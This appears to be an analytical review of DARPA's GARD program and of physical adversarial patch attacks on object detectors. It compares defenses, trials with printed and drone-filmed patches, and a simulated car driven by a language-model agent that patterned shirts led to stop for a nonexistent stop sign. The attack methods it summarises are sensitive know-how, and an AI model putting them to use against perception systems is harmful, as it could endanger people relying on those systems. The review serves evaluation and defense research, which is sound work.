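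Zheng's team found that PAD held up well and attributed this to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimize. They gave a similar explanation for DIFFender, whose diffusion model adds randomness. In both cases the attack is hard to calculate, but a later attacker may find a way to do it.

Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring. Jedi looks for areas where pixel values are unusually disordered, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. If a patch needs these features to work, removing them to evade the defense also weakens the attack. Yet Jedi and Zmask had some of the lowest scores under ordinary attacks. Their mean average precision for people across the detectors was 0.589 and 0.567 respectively, compared with 0.765 for NutNet. NutNet, however, was more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender. Ranking these defenses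 by ordinary attacks alone would therefore favour a different set than giving more weight to adaptive attacks.

### How much should the attacker know?

A defender can reply that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has full knowledge. Someone who tapes a pattern to a wall seldom has the model's weights, and cannot redesign the pattern for each picture the camera takes. *Segment and Complete* tests an attack that does redesign the pattern for each picture, and describes it as strictly stronger than one that uses a single patch for every picture and position. A defense's low score under such an attack may overstate the danger on a real street.

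The reply is reasonable for estimating risk but not for comparing defenses, because an attacker may learn how a defense works once its developers publish it. Attackers can also beat some defenses without knowing anything about them. Zheng's group tested naturalistic patches, which image generators make to look like animals and other ordinary pictures. Patches from one such method, GNAP, lowered average precision for detecting people to 0.735 with no defense. Average precision was the same with the Segment and Complete defense, which found almost none of the patch area.

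These naturalistic patches are weaker attacks than an older, noisier style, which lowered the undefended score to 0.339. But the defenses recovered much less of the damage they caused. NutNet raised the score by 0.384 against the noisy style and by 0.070 against GNAP. Researchers had often blamed such weak results on fine detail that blends into the surroundings. Zheng's team found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic patches and the others, and concluded that the defenses had learned what a typical patch looks like and failed on anything unfamiliar.

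Retraining on a collection of 94 patch types raised Segment and Complete's score from 0.042 to 0.713 against a style of patch that was not in the collection. It raised the score of another defense, Ad-YOLO, only from 0.183 to 0.224 on the same style, so more variety in training does not guarantee protection against new patches.

### Results on printed patches in 2025

The DISPATCH paper compared five defenses on APRICOT's 873 test photographs. Ma and colleagues tested each patch on the type of detector MITRE had designed it for. The table gives the share of photographs in which the attack succeeded, first averaged over the three detectors and then for SSD alone.

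| Defense | Targeted | Untargeted | Untargeted, SSD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.424 | 0.315 |
| Segment and Complete | 0.030 | 0.411 | 0.437 |
| Jedi | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.231 |
| PAD | 0.017 | 0.338 | 0.301 |
| NutNet | 0.033 | 0.250 | 0.178 |
| DISPATCH | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.171 |

All five defenses greatly reduced targeted errors, which were already rare. They were less effective against untargeted errors, and Segment and Complete caused SSD to make more of them. Ma's group noticed that detectors sometimes report a blacked-out patch as an object, which could explain the increase. DISPATCH fills the area with natural-looking content, which avoids the problem in some cases.

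The untargeted rates are hard to interpret. The undefended Faster R-CNN scored 0.589 here, compared with 0.43 when Braunegg and colleagues tested the patches made for it. Ma's description of the scoring omits the original limit on the size of the detected box. If the scoring also omitted this limit, some of the counted attack successes may be correct detections of real objects, which no patch defense should remove.

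This test included no adaptive attacks or new patch styles, because the printed patterns date from 2019. Ma's group tested adaptive attacks and naturalistic patches only on INRIA-Person, inserting the patches digitally. They also printed one new pattern, 12 inches square, and selected 600 video frames of a person wearing it. Indoors, the pattern hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defense and 20% with DISPATCH. They counted the person as hidden unless the detector's confidence exceeded 0.9, a strict threshold that makes the undefended detector look especially bad.

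Zheng and colleagues captured 540 frames of 30 types of printed patch at different distances, angles and light levels. Defenses that did well on digital patches generally did well on the printed ones too, but PAD dropped behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches. The defenses performed worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on. PAD also took around 30 seconds per picture in these tests, far too long for a moving car, while Segment and Complete took a small fraction of a second.

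### What GARD reported

DARPA set numerical goals for GARD, but its *GARD* page gives no DFOM or DIBD score for any team, so the page doesn't show whether any defense met its goal. DARPA may have published final scores elsewhere.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that defensive capabilities from GARD had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the Defense Department. It also reported that Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, discussed the work at a public event that March. Intel's *Security in AI* promotes the simulation toolkits developed under GARD as a way for developers to evaluate models before deployment. These accounts show that the program's products had users or were being promoted to them, but they do not show that the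 defenses met their goals.

The two GARD-funded papers give a rough idea of how close the teams came. The table shows DFOM under standard and adaptive attacks, calculated from the papers' published scores. The Segment and Complete scores are for 100-by-100-pixel patches, and the PatchZero scores are for Masked PGD.

| Defense and test | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, COCO | 0.88 | 0.86 |
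| Segment and Complete, xView | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| PatchZero, Pascal VOC | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Under adaptive attack, three of the five results exceed the second-phase DFOM goal of 0.7 for images. None reaches the final goal of 0.95, even under the standard attack. Each team chose its own attacks, so these scores are unofficial, and GARD's government evaluator might have chosen harder attacks.

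In some tests, no defense that simply erases the patch could reach the final goal. A perfect patch finder would have a DFOM of 0.94 on RESISC-45 and 0.85 on Pascal VOC. On ImageNet its DFOM would be nearly 1, because the patch covered only 2% of the picture.

Results are even less consistent on DIBD, which compares a defense with a baseline. With adversarial training as the baseline, Segment and Complete scores about 7 on COCO under the adaptive attack, more than twice the final goal of 3. PatchZero scores only 1.1 on RESISC-45, although its DFOM there is slightly higher. Adversarial training had recovered 77% of the lost points on those scenes, so a defense that recovered all of them would have scored only 1.3.

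## 2024–2026: how the tests differed from battlefield conditions, and what followed

DARPA had put military systems and datasets out of scope, so a defense that met all of the agency's numerical goals would have done so on civilian data. How far those results would apply to a battlefield depends on how the tests differed from military use. In some ways the tests made attacks look more dangerous than they would be in the field, and in others they left out dangers an army would face.

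### Targets and sensors

APRICOT's patches were meant to make detectors report apples, suitcases and potted plants, and the CARLA tests involve vehicles and pedestrians. In Armory's suite, the xView satellite dataset comes closest to military targets, with classes that include cargo planes, ships and storage tanks. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency assembled it for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

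Most of the image tests used colour pictures, some with depth data. DARPA had mentioned infrared as an option for the later phases, but Armory's list of scenarios has no test with a thermal camera. Thermal cameras record heat, which coloured ink patterns are not designed to control. A patch optimized for colour pictures would probably have little effect on a thermal sensor, so the colour tests overstate the threat to a system that relies on one.

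The scenario with radar and optical satellite images looks more worrying. Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* reports that the classifier was 58.3% accurate without an attack. A patch at the smallest setting, 5% of the picture, lowered accuracy to zero, whether the attacker altered the optical image or the radar image. Random guessing among the 17 possible labels would be right about 6% of the time. JPEG compression left accuracy at zero.

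This is a serious warning to anyone who hopes a second sensor will protect the first, but the test probably overstates the threat to radar by a wide margin. The attacker in the test writes numbers straight into the radar data. A real attacker would need reflectors or a transmitter that produced the same numbers in the same pixels, and the scenario doesn't require proof that this is possible.

The tests also left out most of the ways armies already deceive observers, such as nets, smoke and dummy vehicles. Hartnett and colleagues pointed out that cheap ways to hide or fake an object already exist, and that an adversarial patch would be most interesting if it worked better than these. A defense that has learned to find bright printed squares may not help against a camouflage net.

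### How large a patch looks from a distance

Distance affects a patch attack because it limits how many pixels the pattern can occupy. For APRICOT, a rough calculation gives the distance from the camera to the card. If a square of side $s$ fills a share $f$ of a picture in the usual 4:3 shape, the width $w$ of the visible scene at that distance and the distance $d$ itself are

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{4s^2}{3f}} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{w}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

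where $\theta$ is the camera's horizontal field of view. A 10-inch card is 0.254 m wide and typically filled 2% of the picture, so the visible scene was about 2.1 m wide. Assuming a field of view of 65 degrees, the phone was about 1.6 m from the card. Braunegg and colleagues give the size of each photograph as about 12 megapixels, which makes the card about 490 pixels across. With the same phone, it would shrink to 7 pixels at a distance of about 114 m.

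The largest panels in Armory's street-level test images fill 1% of an 800-by-600-pixel picture, which is a square of about 69 by 69 pixels. In a satellite image at xView's resolution of 0.3 m per pixel, a panel 2 m wide covers only about 7 by 7 pixels. It would have to be almost 21 m wide to fill 69 by 69.

| Situation | Real width of the pattern | Width in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT card, photographed from 1.6 m | 0.25 m | 490 pixels |
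| Largest CARLA street-level test panel | Varies with distance | 69 pixels |
| Smallest patch in the xView test | 15 m | 50 pixels |
| 2 m panel in a satellite image | 2 m | 7 pixels |

The xView row uses the same conversion. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) reports tests with patches 50, 75 and 100 pixels wide. If Armory kept the images at their original resolution, these patches would measure 15, 22.5 and 30 m on the ground. The smallest would cover 225 square metres, a little less than a tennis court, and the largest 900.

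The smallest of these patches halved the detector's score. An attacker might paint a pattern that size on a warehouse roof but could not carry it on a vehicle. A person looking at the image would also notice it. Someone with a portable sheet could therefore do less to a satellite system than the xView scores suggest.

The danger of a patch depends on more than how many pixels it fills. A pattern on a truck's roof covers the same share of the truck at any camera height, and as the camera climbs, the detector also has fewer pixels for recognizing the truck. APRICOT's distances are also fairly realistic for a small drone, which may fly within a few metres of its target. The tests overstate the danger most for small patterns viewed from high aircraft or satellites.

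### Patterns filmed from a building and a drone

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) used printed patterns to attack a YOLOv3 detector. They had full access to the detector, which they had trained to find cars in overhead pictures. They filmed the patterns in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 m.

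One pattern was a 1,189 by 841 mm sheet for the roof of a car. The other was three strips, each 3,200 by 200 mm, laid on the ground around the car. An attacker could prepare the strips in advance and drive the car into position without altering it. The optimization used Expectation over Transformation, scaling the pattern to roughly its real size in the scene and rotating it by up to 20 degrees.

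YOLOv3 gives every possible box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. For each car, Du and colleagues divided the average score in frames with the pattern by the average in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means that the average score was three quarters lower with the pattern.

| Place and pattern | Car and conditions | Remaining objectness |
|---|---|---|
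| Side street, roof | Grey, moving | 0.343 |
| Side street, roof | Grey, parked in sun / shade | 0.251 / 0.255 |
| Side street, roof | White, moving | 0.286 |
| Side street, roof | White, parked in sun / shade | 0.285 / 0.197 |
| Side street, ground strips | Grey / white, parked in sun | 0.429 / 0.748 |
| Car park, roof | Grey / white, parked in sun | 0.509 / 0.746 |
| Car park, roof | Blue, parked in shade | 0.208 |

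These ratios give a rough idea of whether a patch would hide a car from the detector, although they are not success rates. The paper's examples of unpatched cars mostly scored about 0.9, and the team used 0.5 as the detection threshold. A ratio below about 0.56 would put such a car under the threshold, and nine of the eleven ratios are that low. Because the ratios are averages, the detector could still find a car in some frames.

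The attack clearly worked better than anything in APRICOT's photographs, but the attackers had optimized each pattern on several hundred pictures of the same street or car park. The trial also involved only three cars and had no printed control. In a digital test on the car park, a roof pattern of random colours lowered objectness by 51%, compared with 88% for the optimized pattern. Simply covering the roof with something colourful may therefore account for much of the effect in the filmed trial.

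All eleven physical scores in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) are identical to those of Du and colleagues, and so are the total numbers of frames. The two papers are therefore best counted as one physical trial, not as independent confirmation of the result.

Woo and Lee's digital results strengthen the doubt about controls. The detector's mAP was 56.2% on clean pictures of the side street, 20.0% with a random pattern on each roof and 6.0% with an optimized one. The random pattern alone therefore caused 72% of the loss for roofs, and it caused 59% for strips on the ground. Woo and Lee nevertheless attributed the drop mainly to the optimized patterns, which fits their objectness scores better than their mAP.

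They also concluded that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimization did not improve the attack. The objectness results support this, as roof patterns made with simulated weather reduced objectness by 54%, compared with 73% for patterns made without it. But the weather-trained patterns were more effective by mAP, lowering the detector's score to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the others. Which patterns would serve an attacker better depends on which measure better predicts whether the detector misses the car.

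### A desert trial with no successful frame

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, got the opposite result with a Jeep in the California desert. They hired a drone photographer, who recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 m). The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 m) square. The team fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route, then ran the footage through four versions of Faster R-CNN. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

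The same patterns had worked digitally. On overhead car pictures, the larger pattern lowered one detector's mAP from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 0.27. The patterns also worked when the team inserted them digitally into the desert footage. Close-up phone photographs of the printed sheets produced many false detections, so printing had probably not destroyed the pattern, although the control photograph showed a white wall rather than another colourful sheet.

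The team suspected that scale was the cause. One pattern was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel, or 48 m on the ground. The printed sheet was about 40 times smaller in each direction. The drone flew much lower than a satellite, which made up some of the difference. If its camera had a 65-degree field of view and pointed straight down, a high-definition frame would span about 155 m of desert, and the sheet would be about 15 pixels wide.

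That is still less than a tenth of the width the team had optimized the pattern for. In one of their digital examples, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They had used random resizing for only one pattern, and the range, from half to double size, was far short of a tenfold change.

| | Street and car park trial | Desert trial |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
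| Roof pattern | 1.19 by 0.84 m | 1.2 by 1.2 m |
| Pictures used in optimization | The same street and car park | Other aerial and satellite images |
| Size during optimization | Close to the real size in the scene | Usually fixed at 160 or 320 pixels |
| Aim of the optimization | Lower the detector's objectness scores | Increase the detector's overall error |
| Result | Objectness fell to 20–75% of its usual level | No successful frame |

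The attack method was also a poor choice. Hartnett and colleagues used Robust DPatch from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which did much less damage than Adversarial Patch in Armory's CARLA tests. It tended to create false objects on the patch, so it was poorly suited to hiding the Jeep it was attached to, as the team recognized. The detector in their published example frames was also weak, with an mAP of 0.05 on xView, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the public challenge.

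Their paper concludes that adversarial examples do not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with the models and attacks of the time. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a pattern optimized for the wrong scale and place can fail completely, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The trial by Du and colleagues suggests that an attacker who knows the right scale and place has a much better chance, at least from 60 m.

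Neither trial involved a military vehicle or a high-flying aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) comes closer in its choice of target, proposing patches to hide aircraft from aerial detectors in the physical world. *CBA* (2023) criticizes earlier methods for having to cover the target itself, and presents attacks that use the background instead. A pattern on the ground might be more practical than repainting a large aircraft on a runway, but the aircraft's owner would still have to lay the pattern where the overhead camera would see it.

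### What an enemy would know

Most of Armory's patch results come from white-box attacks, which assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model. An army would try to keep its model secret, so these results overstate what an enemy could do at the start of a war. However, Du and colleagues noted that an attacker might gain full knowledge if the defender used a known open-source model, or if the attacker obtained the software and reverse-engineered it. A drone that crashes in enemy territory could give the attacker that software.

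It is harder for an attacker to know the scene in advance. In the CARLA tests, the attacker can optimize a pattern for the exact picture in which it will appear. An enemy who lays a sheet beside a road doesn't know where the next drone will fly, what lens it will carry or how bright the day will be. The desert trial gave the attackers the models and their training data but no pictures of the test site, which is more realistic. White-box attacks on fixed scenes therefore overstate the threat, because they assume the attacker knows both the model and the scene.

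The restriction to published attacks, by contrast, makes the tests understate what a capable enemy could do. A state with its own laboratories could develop a method in secret and hold it back until it mattered. It could also watch an opponent's drones for many months and improve its patterns based on how they react.

### From a wrong label to a wrong action

A detector is usually one part of a larger system. A car or drone may compare several frames, use other sensors and apply rules before it acts. Suppose a patch causes an error in 40% of frames and the vehicle reacts only when five frames in a row agree. If the errors are independent, all five frames are wrong about 1% of the time ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). If the patch fools either a whole sequence or none of it, the rate stays at 40%, even though accuracy on single images is the same in both cases.

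Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested a simulated car that acted on its own detections. This is called a closed-loop test because each decision changes what the camera sees next. In the CARLA simulator, they put a pattern on pedestrians' shirts to make the car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. The car ran Simlingo, driving software that uses a language model to interpret camera images. Of the 27 driving agents they considered, only Simlingo reliably obeyed stop signs.

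They made the pattern with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, using a method by Brown and colleagues, and optimized it on a YOLOv5 detector for a transfer attack. To make the pattern less suspicious, they started from a photograph of a red camellia and penalized changes to it. YOLOv5 detected a false stop sign in 32.6% of cases with the altered flower and 0.7% with the ordinary flower.

The team then removed the stop sign from an intersection and placed pedestrians there. In some tests, two pedestrians each wore half the picture, so that the halves lined up from the car's point of view. In others, the pedestrians walked at about the car's speed to stay in view. The table shows in how many runs out of ten the car came to a full stop for a supposed stop sign.

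| On the shirts | One, standing | One, walking | Two, standing | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single pedestrian wearing the pattern never caused the car to stop, but Simlingo reported a stop sign more often. It did so an average of 18.2 times per run with one patterned shirt at the intersection, compared with 10.1 times when the shirt was plain and 6.0 times when nobody was there. The attack would have counted as a success in a test that measured only wrong reports.

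The tests with two people showed even more clearly that more stop-sign reports did not mean more stops. Two standing pedestrians with the pattern produced 25.8 reports per run, but the car never stopped. Two walking pedestrians produced 22.3, and the car stopped in half the runs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggested that the moving pattern stayed in view longer and slowed the car before the intersection, making a full stop more likely.

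The evidence that the adversarial pattern caused the stops is weak. The car stopped five times out of ten with the pattern, three times with an ordinary flower, once with plain shirts and never with the single pedestrian. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.65 for the pattern against the flower and 0.14 against plain shirts. The difference from the single pedestrian is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.03. The experiment is good evidence that reports and actions can differ, but it doesn't establish that the adversarial pattern worked better than the flower.

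The pattern's size also affected the results. When the team put the pattern on a stop-sign pole, the car stopped much as it did for a real sign. It also stopped when they enlarged a pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a sign. The same pattern failed on a shirt of normal size.

GARD's published scenarios have no equivalent test. The tracking tests cover errors over time, but no vehicle acts on the tracker's output. By this measure, tests on single images probably overstate the threat from brief errors. They can also understate the threat from persistent errors, since one sustained error could matter more for a military drone than thousands of isolated mistakes. For example, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a method by Hanfeld and colleagues in which one drone carries a patch in front of another, which then follows the patch instead of the person it was tracking.

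### What an error costs

Mean average precision does not measure the harm an error causes, which depends on what the system does next. An analyst may lose a few seconds to a false detection of a vehicle in a satellite image. If a missile is guided by a false detection, it could kill people and waste a scarce weapon. Missing a real vehicle could allow an attack on the soldiers it was approaching.

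Suppose one defense leaves a detector with 10 missed vehicles and 100 false alarms, and another leaves it with 20 missed vehicles and 10 false alarms. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the second defense is much better, with 30 errors against 110. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the first is better, with a weighted total of 300 against 410. The first defense becomes the better one when a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

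DARPA wrote in its solicitation that each scenario would have its own priorities and might penalize some kinds of error more heavily than others. Armory scores missed, false and mislabelled objects separately, so users can weight each kind of error themselves. The published scenarios do not supply weights, however, and a civilian test could hardly have set them for a weapon. An attack could do less harm than its score suggests if a person checks each detection, and far more if the system acts alone or the person has learned to trust it.

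### Did GARD's physical tests take place?

DARPA had promised at least one physical scenario in each of GARD's three phases. APRICOT counts as one on a generous reading, since Armory supported the dataset by December 2020, around the planned end of the first phase. But the photographs were taken before the teams began their work, and no team's defense was tested with a live camera.

Armory's public list of scenarios includes no physical test for the other two phases, because software inserts the patterns in D-APRICOT and the CARLA scenes. The sound tests do not use a real room either. The speaker-identification scenario assumes a perfect acoustic channel, with no echoes or background noise. Some of the speech-recognition tests add one simulated echo path.

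The public record shows only that one dataset of printed patches was available for GARD's first phase, not that every phase included a physical test. The program's evaluators may have run other physical tests without publishing them.

### The case for limited tests

The physical trials show why a program might prefer stored and simulated scenes. Du and colleagues could not try every combination of car, light and movement because they needed aviation approval and people to run each session. The desert trial produced 42 gigabytes of video but few numbers, and nobody can recreate that day's dust and glare to test a new defense. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used a simulator because a real test would have been expensive and could have injured pedestrians.

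Open tests also let outsiders find mistakes. Zheng's group bypassed Segment and Complete because its method was public, and Xu's group rebuilt GARD's overhead scenes and showed how the insertion step misled the attack. Neither group could have done this with a classified test on a secret drone. Universities could also take part without security clearances, and their students could publish the results.

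Civilian scenes were also a reasonable choice for basic research, because they can reveal why defenses fail. For example, researchers can use CARLA to find out whether a defense fails when the camera moves slightly, without putting military vehicles in the scene.

The argument does not justify every gap. Printing a few harmless cards for APRICOT would have cost little, and converting xView's patch sizes to metres takes one multiplication. A test with a simulated vehicle that acts on its detections could have been as open and repeatable as the rest of the suite. These changes would have made GARD's tests considerably more informative about military use while keeping the civilian targets.

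### JATIC, RAITE and SABER

The Pentagon's later work is split between developing shared tools and testing actual systems. Through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which is one of the shared-tool efforts, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office develops software for people across the department who test AI models. JATIC builds on GARD's tools. The US Army contract that helped pay for armory-library was for JATIC, and IBM developed HEART, an extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for the program.

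This toolkit lets a military tester run published attacks on a department's own model and data, which removes GARD's restriction to civilian targets. The problems of scale and digital insertion remain. A tester who pastes a 50-pixel patch into a satellite image gets a score for a pattern 15 m wide, even if the image is the department's own. The toolkit also provides no evidence about a military model until someone runs it on that model and publishes the result.

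The Robust AI Test Event (RAITE) is part of the move towards field testing. Such events can include the distance, weather and vehicle movement that stored pictures leave out. RAITE's results would be most useful if the organizers published the camera's height, the printed size of each pattern, the number of frames and the results for harmless control patterns. The aerial trials from 2021 and 2022 are hard to compare because some of this information is missing or differs between them.

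DARPA's SABER program, solicited in 2025, goes furthest towards operational use. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. GARD compared defenses on common data, whereas an operational red team tries to make a particular system fail. The team can attack whichever part is weakest, for example by jamming a radio link if that is easier than printing an adversarial patch.

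This addresses the objection Gilmer's group raised in 2018, that nobody had identified an attacker who would need the attacks in the literature. It also gives up some of what made GARD useful to outsiders. An enemy could use detailed findings to choose where to strike, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to keep them secret. The solicitation describes what DARPA wanted to buy, so it is not evidence of how any system performed.
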